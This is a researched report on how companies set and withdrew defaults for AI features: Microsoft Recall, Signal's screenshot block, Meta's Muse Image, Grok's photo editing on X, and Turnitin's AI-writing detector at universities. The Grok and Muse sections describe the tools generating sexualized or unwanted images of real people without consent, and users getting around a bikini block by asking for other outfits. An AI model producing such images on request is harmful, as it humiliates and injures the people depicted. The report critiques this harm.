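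Microsoft has also been testing Project Pantheon, an app that saves only the items the user selects. People can add web pages, files, screenshots and recordings to it, then search them with AI (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*). It is a separate app that people have to install from Microsoft's store, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*. Recall, by contrast, saves nearly everything after the user agrees once.

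This gives people much more control, but it loses much of what makes Recall useful, because people often search for things they didn't realize they would need and so wouldn't have saved. The app may also be less private in one respect than Recall, which does its analysis on the computer. The test version can use AI models in the cloud, and it could let other companies' AI tools read what people have saved.

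Microsoft has not announced the app or confirmed that it is related to Recall. In November 2026 the German site FinanzNachrichten carried a report, *Windows 11* (2026), that Microsoft apparently plans to release Recall more widely after some changes. Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity* describes a similar feature from OpenAI.

### Home computers and managed computers

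On a home computer that can run it, Recall is available but off until the owner turns it on. On a computer that an employer or school manages, Windows removes Recall by default. An administrator has to allow it, and then each user still has to opt in. Administrators can't turn on snapshots for other users or view those users' snapshots.

These two steps together can keep use very low. If a fifth of organizations allowed Recall and a tenth of their staff then turned it on, it would run on about 2% of managed computers.

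Microsoft first said, in June 2024, that administrators of managed computers would be able to block Recall's snapshots, which suggests that employees could have turned them on wherever nobody had blocked them. Later that year it announced, in a passage quoted by the Swedish security company Assured, that Recall would be off on all commercial devices until an administrator allowed it. Administrators therefore don't need to act, or even know about Recall, to keep it off. Microsoft's *Policy CSP WindowsAI* still listed the same default in April 2026.

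A company can have good reasons for choosing different defaults for homes and workplaces. Microsoft turns some new features off by default for organizations to give them time to prepare, according to its *Enterprise feature control in Windows 11*. It typically does this when a feature changes how people work or requires administrators to do something first, and Recall does both.

There are probably other reasons, too. Much of what appears on a work computer is about clients, patients or students, and the employer may be legally responsible for it. A searchable archive of it could break the employer's own rules on how long to keep records. Asking is also easier at work, because one administrator can decide for thousands of computers, and making such decisions is part of the job. Homes have no administrator, so if Microsoft removed Recall from home computers as well, most people who might like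 it would never come across it.

Requiring employees to opt in for themselves addresses a different risk, that an employer might use Recall to watch its staff. A manager can still pressure employees to turn it on, but would need their help to see the snapshots.

Personal computers that people also use for work are the weak point. No administrator manages them, so the home default applies and the owner can turn Recall on. In its guide, Microsoft warns employers that its access-control systems have no built-in rule for Recall on such computers. Even if a university kept Recall off every computer it owns, student records could still end up in snapshots on a lecturer's own laptop.

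### Other people's messages

Someone who turns on Recall also makes that choice for everyone who writes to them. Recall can save a friend's message or photo when it appears on the screen. Nobody asks the friend, who probably doesn't know that Recall is on. Some messaging apps let people set messages to disappear after a day or a week, but that doesn't delete a snapshot of the message.

Recall's filters do not solve this problem. Excluding particular apps and websites is again the owner's choice. The automatic filter looks for information such as passwords and card numbers, so it would usually miss a message about an illness or a divorce.

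A message is more likely to be saved by Recall when it goes to a group. Suppose 1% of people have Recall running and have not excluded their messaging app. A message to one person then has a 1% chance of being saved in a snapshot. For a message to a group with 50 other members, the chance that at least one of their computers saves it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If 10% of people have Recall running, the chance is over 99%. These figures are too high for real conversations, since many people read messages only on their phones, but they show that an opt-in default also protects people who never see the setting, though less so as the group grows.

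### Signal's protective default

The messaging app Signal responded to Recall by announcing on its blog on May 21, 2025, that its Windows 11 program would block screenshots of its window by default (jlund, 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*). The program uses the same technique that stops people from taking screenshots of films, so Recall captures only a blank space. People can turn the setting off in the privacy menu after confirming that they have read a warning.

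Each person's setting blocks Recall only on their own computer, so someone who wants to keep a message out of Recall depends on the recipient's setting, which they can't see or change. This is a strong argument for having the block on by default. If it were opt-in, the people who care least about privacy would rarely turn it on, and everything their friends sent them would be exposed to Recall. When it is on by default, a sender can reasonably expect that most recipients have left it on.

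The block is on by default across Windows 11, so it affects people who never asked for it. It stops all ordinary screenshots of Signal, including harmless ones, and jlund acknowledges that screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor sight may not work properly. Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs, so many people put up with the inconvenience on computers where Recall could never have run, though the block does protect them from other programs that capture the screen.

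jlund blames Microsoft for this, because it gave app developers no more precise way to keep their content out of Recall. Recall already skips private browsing windows in supported browsers, and jlund argues that private messages deserve at least as much care. Beaumont also complained that apps had no way to opt out. Microsoft's guide, however, describes the screenshot block as a simple feature for developers to add. The two positions are compatible: an app can keep itself out of Recall, but only by blocking every other screenshot program too.

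On April 3, 2026, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that they would be able to stop Recall from saving sensitive content. Recall leaves out only the window with that content and keeps the rest of the snapshot. This control is off by default and works through an organization's policies, so it does not protect someone using Signal at home. According to Signal's *Screen Security* help page, Signal was still blocking screenshots on Windows 11 by default in August 2026.

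## Meta and Grok image tools that used other people's photos

Most defaults affect the people who can change them, but the defaults in two image tools mainly affected other people, much as Recall can capture a friend's messages. Meta's Muse Image let anyone make AI pictures from a stranger's public Instagram photos unless the stranger had opted out. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, altered photos of real people on request, and many users asked for sexualized versions. Meta withdrew the feature after about three days. X took about 11 days to introduce a first, partial restriction, and Grok was still producing such images months later.

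### Muse Image and public Instagram accounts

Meta launched Muse Image on July 7, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) presents it as the first image generation model from the company's Superintelligence Labs. People could use it to generate a picture from a description or edit one they already had. Engadget's *Meta's new Muse Image model accepts Instagram accounts as a prompt* reports that it was available in the US through the Meta AI app, Instagram and WhatsApp.

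One Meta AI function let people generate new images from a public Instagram account's photos by mentioning the account in their request. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that this worked with any adult's public account and that Meta did not notify owners when someone used their photos. Metricool's *Meta Launches Muse Image* reported that the function excluded private accounts and the accounts of people under 18. Other owners could opt out, but images already made from their photos stayed up.

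Objections came within days. One social media user, quoted in eWeek's *Meta’s Muse Image Brings AI Photo Creation Into Instagram, WhatsApp*, called the function "a privacy landmine waiting to detonate". The advocacy group Public Citizen called it an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA wanted Meta to get people's consent before anyone could use their likeness. SAG-AFTRA, the largest union for actors, advised its members and other Instagram users to opt out, and posted instructions. According to The Express Tribune's *SAG-AFTRA urges members to opt out as Meta faces backlash* (2026), the union argued that making participation the default put an unfair burden on users.

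AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026) reported that Allegra Spender, an Australian member of parliament, also opted out and criticized the automatic opt-in. If the tool was then available only in the US, the default applied to Australians who couldn't use it themselves.

On July 10, Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's Superintelligence Labs, told Axios that the company was "being thoughtful" about what to do next. That afternoon, Meta added a note to its launch announcement, 76 hours and 40 minutes after first posting it, saying that the function had "missed the mark" and was no longer available.

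Meta removed only the ability to mention other people's accounts and kept the Muse Image model. Some coverage, including *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026), incorrectly described the removal of the whole feature from Instagram and the Meta AI app. PPC Land reported that Meta still planned to offer the model to advertisers within weeks. People can also still upload photos to Muse Image, so someone could presumably save a picture from a public account and use that. This takes more effort than typing a username, and Meta's filters against sexual, violent or defamatory images of real people would still apply.

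Google withdrew an AI feature from Google Earth even faster that summer, after a single day, according to *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026). This shows that large companies can turn features off quickly when they decide to.

### How X restricted Grok

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. People can write to Grok's account in a public conversation on X, and it replies there. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain how this changed the way people make fake sexual images. Previously, someone had to find a suitable tool, get a photo of the person, generate the image in private and then publish it elsewhere. On X, the photo is often already there and Grok's reply is public, so a single request can replace all these steps.

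X introduced a feature for altering photos of real people on December 29, 2025, according to The Independent. Sexualized images were soon common. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1, according to Computer Weekly. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from December 31 to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

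According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X's safety team warned at the start of January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The warning put the responsibility on users and left the tool unchanged. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, first contacted X about the deepfakes on January 5.

X imposed the first restriction on January 8 or 9, depending on the source, by limiting image generation through Grok's public account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but paying users could still request the same edits. The Verge, quoted in Mashable's *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns*, found that anyone on X could still use Grok's editing tools for free elsewhere on the site.

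On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The rule applied to all users, including paying users, and in principle it applied everywhere. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that X also said it would stop people from generating pictures of real people in such clothing, but only where this was illegal.

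The Washington Times (2026) noted the next day that, according to multiple reports, the new block was not yet working. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that requests for bikinis mostly failed, but that Grok still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still generate sexual images in private.

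These gaps probably explain some of what Fontana and colleagues found later. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, 2026, and examined the 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 (3.05% of the 50,041) a user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had produced one. Excluding the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture, the share was 2.94%.

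Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved swimwear, while 54.1% involved a sexualized outfit. The block on bikinis may have worked and led people to ask for other clothes. A company can easily announce a rule against particular garments, but people can get much the same image by asking for different ones.

### How many images Grok made

There are two main estimates of the number of sexualized images from the weeks before the first restriction. Conger and colleagues, reporting for the New York Times, examined 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7. They used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, and people checked some of the results. The reporters concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualized images of women. They gave no margin of error, but with so many images, mistakes by the models are a larger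 concern than sampling error.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualized, which implies a total of about 3 million. It identified 101 as sexualized images that probably showed children, which implies a total of about 23,000.

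At the 95% confidence level, the 65% figure has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images, and it ranges from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

These margins cover only sampling error, and the definition of a sexualized image affects the count much more. CCDH counted images of men, women and children, including people in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's bikini picture would presumably count. It did not determine whether anyone had consented, according to the Particle.news summary *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The New York Times figure covers only women and a slightly shorter period. Three million is therefore a reasonable estimate of sexualized images, but the number made without consent is unknown.

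The 3% from February and March is not directly comparable to the 65%, because Fontana and colleagues counted conversations rather than images, and only those in which the user explicitly asked for a sexualized image of a real person. The problem almost certainly shrank after January, but by less than the ratio of the two percentages suggests.

The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

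### What the delay cost

These estimates allow a rough calculation of what would have happened if X had acted as quickly as Meta. The table applies each daily rate to three periods starting with the launch on December 29. The first is three days, which is about how long Meta took. The other two end when X introduced its first restriction, after about 11 days, and when it announced the wider block, after 16.

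| Source of the rate | Images per day | 3 days | 11 days | 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 161,000 | 480,000 | 1.8 million | 2.6 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 200,000 | 600,000 | 2.2 million | 3.2 million |
| CCDH | 273,000 | 820,000 | 3.0 million | 4.4 million |

The calculation assumes that Grok produced images at a constant rate and that a withdrawal would have stopped all of them immediately. The last column also assumes that the first restriction had no effect, but it did reduce the number of images, so the figures in that column are too high. The 11-day column is a better measure of the actual delay.

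The figures in the three-day column are probably too high as well, because the surge began only on the third day, December 31. CCDH's total for the 11 days was about 4.6 million images of all kinds, and the New York Times counted 4.4 million in the last nine. That leaves about 200,000 for the first two days, compared with almost 490,000 a day afterward. If December 31 was a typical day of the surge, and 65% of the images were sexualized throughout, Grok produced about 450,000 sexualized images in the first three days. This figure is rough because it comes from subtracting one group's rounded total from another's, but it suggests that acting on Meta's timetable would have prevented about 2.5 million of the 3 million sexualized images.

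Some of the people who made those images would have used other tools instead, so the total across all tools would have fallen by less than Grok's output. Other tools had less reach, though. Conger and colleagues noted that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted that many sexualized images of women about every five hours, although a still image takes less work to make than a video.

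X knew about the problem for most of this time. Its safety team responded publicly at the start of January, about a week before the first restriction. The delay came mainly from deciding what to do, as with Apple's news summaries. At 200,000 images a day, putting off the decision until the next morning allows about 100,000 more images to be made.

No comparable figures exist for Muse Image, so nobody knows how many people Meta's quick withdrawal protected. Meta acted faster than xAI, although its problem seems to have been less serious. The typical harm was probably much smaller because Meta's filters were supposed to block sexual images.

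### Why removal does not bring the images back

Turning off an image tool stops it from making new images, but people can still send the ones they have downloaded to friends or post them on other sites. The company that made the tool has no control over those copies. Meta advertised that people could download Muse Image's pictures and share them anywhere.

On January 15, a week after the first restriction, 29 of the 101 sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still up on X, according to Holyrood. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that an image could remain available through its direct link even after X had removed the post. X promised to remove posts with child sexual abuse or non-consensual nudity, but that probably left out many of the images people objected to, because a picture of an adult edited into a bikini may not count as either.

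Victims can report images, but reporting has worked badly on X in the past. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit in which other researchers reported sexual images to X. X removed none within three weeks when the reports cited non-consensual nudity, but removed them quickly when the reports cited copyright violations. This suggests that X was able to act but gave copyright complaints priority. Copyright doesn't help every victim, because it usually belongs to whoever took the photo, who may not be the person in it.

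As in the first section's model, this residual harm grows with the number of images made. If people saved a hypothetical 5% of them before X deleted every post, 150,000 out of 3 million would remain on other people's devices, compared with 22,500 out of 450,000.

A victim can't be sure that every copy of an image is gone, and the harm may continue even if it is. In an earlier study that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse and described lasting effects on their lives, including isolation and damaged relationships.

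### What regulators have done

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on January 12, 2026. It called X's January 14 restrictions a "welcome development" but kept the investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined on February 3 that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, and in February and March it planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts. The exclusion of xAI matters because X's restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

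Ofcom's investigation was still open on October 14, when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints, and had not issued even a provisional finding. It had discovered that some accounts without age verification could see pornography on X. X fixed the problem, which Ofcom said was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to block access to the site.

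On the same day, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when users said those people had not consented.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation was still unresolved on December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) criticized X's risk assessments in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. X had not mentioned Grok as a possible risk in any of its three annual reports, and in one X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. Vergnolle argues that platforms should not be free to leave a built-in AI tool out of these reports.

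California's attorney general has also investigated xAI, and several countries blocked Grok or opened investigations of their own, according to LexisNexis.

An EU ban on AI tools for making non-consensual sexual images took effect on December 2, 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, it covers tools made for that purpose and AI systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. The second part would probably be the relevant one for a general tool like Grok. It requires companies to act before release, before any images are made. Vergnolle questions whether new rules are the best approach when regulators have not yet enforced the existing ones.

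Public pressure worked much faster than any of these procedures. Meta withdrew its function before any regulator had ruled on it, and X introduced its first restriction before Ofcom had opened a case. But pressure doesn't protect people reliably. Hollywood's main union and a powerful agency were among those who objected to Muse Image, and many victims of such tools have no one that influential to speak for them.

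### The companies' reasons

Meta said it had wanted to offer a useful creative tool and let people control whether others could use their public content, which they could do by opting out. It probably also chose an opt-out because the function would have been nearly useless if people had to opt in. Suppose someone wants a picture with three friends. If 10% of people have opted in, and friends choose independently, all three will be available only once in a thousand tries. If 97% have left the default on, all three will be available about 91% of the time. Friends tend to make similar choices, so the real gap would be smaller, but still large.

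This is a real benefit, but it goes mainly to the person making the picture, while the people in it bear most of the risk. A company that chooses a default to make a tool popular with its users gives little weight to everyone else. Email summaries that misquote a sender raise the same problem, but a fake photo of someone is much more personal.

X argued that people who ask Grok for illegal images are the ones at fault. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reported that Musk also accused the UK of wanting to suppress free speech. Punishing users could do some good, because a few people made many of the images. In the data from February and March, nine users accounted for 20.3% of the confirmed cases, or about 34 each. But 669 of the 839 users involved appeared only once, and X can punish them only after the image exists.

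The same data shows a weakness in limiting the tool to paying users. With most features, limiting access to a tenth of people protects about nine-tenths from any faults. With Grok, however, a small number of users could still request images of anyone. Payment may discourage casual users, but someone determined to humiliate a former partner might well pay.

X may also have had commercial reasons to delay. On January 6, its head of product announced that the site had reached its highest engagement ever, but didn't mention the images. Vergnolle thinks xAI left out or removed safeguards for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, and cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. That would help explain why the problem arose, but it doesn't prove that X delayed on purpose.

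### Could an opt-out work for people who had not heard of the tool?

Like the Firefox switch, Meta's opt-out could help only people who knew about it and used it, but they also had to opt out before someone used their photos. For example, if 20% of the people who would have objected to Muse Image had heard about it in its first three days and opted out immediately, the other 80% would still have had no protection.

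Muse Image made this worse by not telling people when someone used their photos. People eventually see an ordinary default-on feature and may look for the setting. But an Instagram user who never opened Meta AI might not have found out unless they saw the news or a friend sent them the picture.

Advance notice would have helped somewhat. If Meta had messaged every account owner a month before launch, those who objected strongly could have opted out in time. But many people ignore such messages, as many did with the Dutch donor registry's 12 million letters. People who ignored Meta's message would have left someone else to decide what to do with their face, whereas ignoring a message about their own email settings mostly affects only themselves.

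When someone first mentioned a friend's account, Meta could instead have sent the friend a request and generated nothing until the friend agreed. This is opt-in, but it avoids the usual problem that people never find the setting. Meta would also ask only the people whose photos someone wanted to use. Celebrities would need a way to refuse all requests at once, and some people would agree without thinking. The picture would take longer to make, which is probably reasonable when it uses someone else's face.

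Even this would not cover the friends, relatives and passers-by who often appear in public Instagram photos, because the account's owner can't really consent for them. Meta excluded the accounts of people under 18, but a child in a parent's public photos may not have an account to exclude.

An opt-out would have protected people even less with Grok, because users could attach any photo to a request. Someone who isn't on X has no settings there and no reason to check. X could keep a list of faces that Grok must not edit, but people would have to know about the list and submit pictures of their faces to join it. The only way to protect people who have never heard of Grok is to block certain kinds of images no matter who is in them, which X began to do on January 14.

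## AI features that reached universities with little or no notice

In April 2023 Turnitin, which checks student work for plagiarism, added an AI-writing detector to the reports teachers were already using. In September 2025 Google added a "homework help" button to its Chrome browser that could answer questions while a student was taking a quiz. Universities, which pay for Turnitin, eventually got a setting to turn the detector off, but they had much less power over Chrome. Similarly, people whose photos Grok edited had no setting to change.

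### What the detector showed teachers

Turnitin compares each paper with other texts and gives the teacher a similarity report showing the passages that match. From April 4, 2023, the report also showed the percentage of the text that AI had probably written. Teachers could click on the percentage to open a copy of the paper with the suspect sentences highlighted.

Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection Capabilities* explains that the software split a paper into overlapping segments of a few hundred words, scored each sentence from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and used the averages to estimate how much of the paper was written by AI. The software treated very predictable wording as a sign of AI because chatbots tend to choose highly probable words and people are less consistent.

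A teacher can check a plagiarism match by reading the source, but the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2023) pointed out on launch day that AI-written text has no source to compare it with. Students couldn't see the percentage, so they couldn't raise a problem before their teacher did.

Turnitin began testing the detector on a sample of incoming papers on March 8, before the launch, and teachers could later see some of the scores.

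### Two weeks' notice or less than a day

Turnitin (2023) announced on February 13 that its AI writing detector could arrive as early as April. On March 21, it emailed customers the exact date, April 4, giving them 14 days' notice. Chapman University (2023) relayed the date that same day. But Vanderbilt University (2023) says it had less than 24 hours' notice and, at first, no option to disable the feature.

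Both accounts may be accurate. Wonkhe's *It looks like you're trying to assess a student* (2023) quotes a message from Turnitin's PR firm saying the company would officially announce the detector the day before switching it on. Vanderbilt may have counted its notice from that announcement, or the March email may not have reached the people who needed it. The email did not mention a way to decline, and universities could not test the detector before it went live, so two weeks' notice gave them enough time to warn teachers but no way to find out how well the detector worked.

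Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, explained the hurry in a message in Canvas Community's *Partner Listing*, addressed to users of Canvas, a popular website for running courses. She wrote that a board of educators had asked for a way to see when students were using AI, and had wanted it "now – not next summer, not next fall". ChatGPT had been out for four months, and a detector released in the fall would have missed that spring's final papers.

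This is a good reason to release the detector in April, but not to turn it on for everyone, since universities that wanted it immediately could have asked for it. Turnitin may also have had a commercial motive. The detector was free until the end of 2023, after which customers had to pay extra, and more universities would probably buy it if their teachers had come to rely on it.

### The suppression list

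Colorado State University avoided the launch of Turnitin's AI detector. The university's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* describes how staff from several offices discussed the detector in the weeks beforehand and recommended a pause. The university then joined other members of Unizin, a consortium of universities, in asking Turnitin to put them on its "suppression list", which kept the tool out of their teachers' reports. The staff objected that nobody could see how Turnitin reached its results, that neither universities nor teachers could turn the score off themselves, and that Turnitin was setting the timetable.

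UK universities negotiated together. In *Our decision to opt-out of using Turnitin’s AI detection tool*, the University of Greenwich says it decided with many other institutions, supported by UCISA and Jisc, two bodies that help universities with technology. A reader commenting on Wonkhe's article describes a last-minute agreement that let UK institutions opt out.

Some universities don't seem to have known that they could opt out. More than three weeks after the launch, the University of Arizona's *Turnitin Adapts to AI* (2023) still warned that Turnitin offered no opt-out and would screen every submission, although UCLA's *Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection “Preview” Feature* had announced an opt-out on launch day.

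Turnitin said that 2% of its customers had asked it not to show the detector's score, according to the student newspaper Honi Soit. Times Higher Education's *Turnitin says one in 10 university essays are partly AI-written* reported that Chechitelli later described the detector as widely used, with 98% of institutions enabling it. But the detector was on by default, so the 98% is weak evidence of approval, like the 96% of Firefox users who left every AI feature on.

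### How many papers would it wrongly flag?

At launch, Turnitin claimed a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that the detector would wrongly flag one in every 100 papers written entirely by people. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022:

75,000 × 0.01 = 750 wrongly flagged papers

The calculation assumes that people wrote all of the papers, which is reasonable for 2022 because ChatGPT came out only on November 30 of that year. If AI had written a tenth of them, the number of wrongly flagged papers would fall to 675. The number also depends on Turnitin's false positive rate. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* gives a measured rate of 0.7%, from 800,000 papers submitted before 2019, which would mean 525 wrongly flagged papers at Vanderbilt.

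In 2023 Turnitin also reported a false-positive rate of about 4% for individual sentences, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023). This rate measures how often the detector highlights a sentence that a person wrote, so multiplying it by the number of papers would be a mistake.

Even with a 1% false-positive rate, the detector could be wrong about more than 1% of the papers it flags. Higher Ed Dive reported that the detector had processed 38.5 million submissions by May 14, 2023, and had found more than 20% AI writing in 9.6% of them, or about 3.7 million. If people wrote 90% of all the submissions without AI, a 1% rate would mean that the detector wrongly flagged about 350,000 papers, or roughly 9% of those 3.7 million.

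The share of flagged students who are innocent is higher in classes where few students use AI. If AI wrote 20 of 1,000 papers and the detector caught all 20, it would also flag about 10 of the other 980, so about a third of the flagged students would be innocent.

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of papers and its errors are independent, a student who writes 40 papers without AI has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose style confuses the detector once is likely to confuse it again, so most students would have a lower risk and a few would face suspicion repeatedly. Vanderbilt cited evidence that AI detectors were more likely to flag people writing in English as a second language.

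Independent tests have had mixed results. *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* (Luckhurst, 2026) describes a study of 81 essays in which Turnitin flagged none of those written entirely by people. But the sample is too small to be a good test of a 1% false positive rate, because even if people had written all 81 essays, a detector with that rate would flag none of them 44% of the time. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) reports that the university's own tests found more than one human text that the detector labeled 100% AI.

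### Why Vanderbilt turned it off

Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's AI detector on August 16, 2023, after 134 days. By then it had tested the tool, met with Turnitin and talked to other universities. Besides the false positives and possible bias, it objected that Turnitin said the detector looked for patterns common in AI writing but would not say which ones. It also doubted that detection could work for long as AI improved, and noted that other companies were abandoning their detectors. OpenAI had closed one that July because of low accuracy.

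Vanderbilt did not recommend switching to a competitor, because teachers would then give students' work to another company with unknown privacy policies. It suggested that teachers compare a suspicious paper with the student's earlier writing, check for made-up sources, and talk to the student.

### What a university needs time to do

A university has to test an AI detector, write guidance for teachers and prepare for appeals. Checking a 1% false positive rate takes many essays. A detector with that rate would flag none of 100 essays written before ChatGPT more than a third of the time. With 3,000 essays, it would flag about 30, and anything from 20 to 40 would be unsurprising. Checking whether the rate is higher for second-language writers requires a large sample of their essays too.

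Teachers need to know what to do when a Turnitin report gives an AI score of 35%. On launch day, Vanderbilt University's *Turnitin’s New AI Writing Detection (and what it means for your teaching)* (2023) warned them that false positives were inevitable and that they should not use the score for grading. According to DeVidi's *AVPA memo* (2023), Waterloo's instructors got the detector on April 6 and a memo urging caution on April 10. Bournemouth University's *Turnitin’s new AI writing detection capability* says students should hear about a new assessment tool well in advance. Bournemouth was still revising its rules on academic offenses to cover AI, and it opted out of the detector partly because the launch fell just before a busy assessment period.

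To handle appeals, a university has to decide what counts as evidence, how students can see the evidence against them, and how quickly someone will hear their case. The University of Melbourne, which adopted the detector in April 2023, does not accept the score alone as grounds for an allegation. But interviews by Farrago, its student magazine, suggest that staff sometimes treat a flag as evidence.

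All this could easily take a semester, so even the 14 days in Turnitin's email were far too few. The length of the notice period matters less if the tool stays off until the university has decided. UBC planned to reconsider over the summer, and in the meantime its students faced no risk from the detector. At Vanderbilt, the detector ran through the end of the academic year while the university decided. UBC's teachers went without any help the tool could have given them with real cheating, but they could still question students about suspicious papers.

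### Accusations that outlast the tool

Switching off an AI detector stops new flags, but universities still have to deal with the accusations already made. Bergin (2025) reports in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that Australian Catholic University took six months to clear Madeleine, a final-year nursing student accused of using AI. Her transcript read "results withheld" in the meantime, which she believes is partly why she didn't get a graduate job. In a paramedic student's case, the university relied on a single report that marked 84% of the essay as AI-written.

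ACU dropped the detector in March 2025, more than a year after it learned of problems, according to internal documents. The documents also showed nearly 6,000 misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, but the university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation and immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence. Emails obtained by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, suggest that the university regularly relied on the detector alone.

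Washington State University had a rule against using a detector's result as the only evidence, but teachers still brought such cases. According to *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a third of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards from 2023 to 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the only evidence was a detector's result. Some of those students may have used AI, but the university put all of them through the process on evidence that was insufficient under its own rules.

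On May 24, 2023, Turnitin doubled its AI detector's minimum length to 300 words and started marking scores below 20% as less reliable. Existing scores stayed the same unless someone submitted the paper again, and teachers could already have acted on scores that the company no longer trusted. A university can review past decisions that relied on the detector, but it can't restore a job offer that a graduate lost because of one.

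### Administrator controls and withdrawals

Administrators got their own setting for the detector on May 16, 2023, 42 days after the launch, according to Turnitin's release notes (2024). At first the setting only hid the score from teachers, and Turnitin kept processing the papers. From November 27, the company stopped running the detector on submissions from institutions that had turned it off. In January 2024 it limited the detector to customers with a particular license, which in effect made the feature opt-in because many universities had to choose to buy it.

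Turnitin now shows no percentage for scores from 1% to 19%, and still aims for a false-positive rate below 1%. Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, says in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* that the company accepts missing some AI writing to avoid unfounded accusations, and that a score should start a conversation.

Many universities have still stopped using the detector. Waterloo dropped it in September 2025 because of unreliability, bias and cost. The University of Cape Town followed on October 1 (Nozulela, 2025, *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin’s AI Score*). The University of the Free State, also in South Africa, planned to stop using AI detectors on July 1, 2026 (Nova News, *UFS to stop AI detection software across all faculties*). Australia's University of New England switched the detector off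 in February 2026 because it now lets students use AI freely in ordinary coursework and tests them under controlled conditions.

Washington State canceled the detector that same month. The university had run 148,547 pieces of work through Turnitin in fall 2024, so a 1% false-positive rate implied up to 1,485 false flags that semester. But teachers complained that the cancellation came mid-semester without warning. Some had used the score as a prompt to look more closely at a paper, which the rules allowed. In *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), the faculty senate accepts that the subscription's renewal date explained the timing, but says that teachers would have benefited from more lead time. People build their work around a tool, so withdrawing it also requires a notice period, unless the tool is doing serious harm.

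A newer dispute is about data rather than accuracy. Turnitin planned to change its license terms on July 14, 2026, to cover the use of AI on student submissions. According to Piatt's *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes* (2026), UK sector bodies intervened the day before, and Turnitin paused the change. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports that Turnitin denies training its AI writing assistant on student work but says it may use anonymized submissions to improve its detection and assessment tools.

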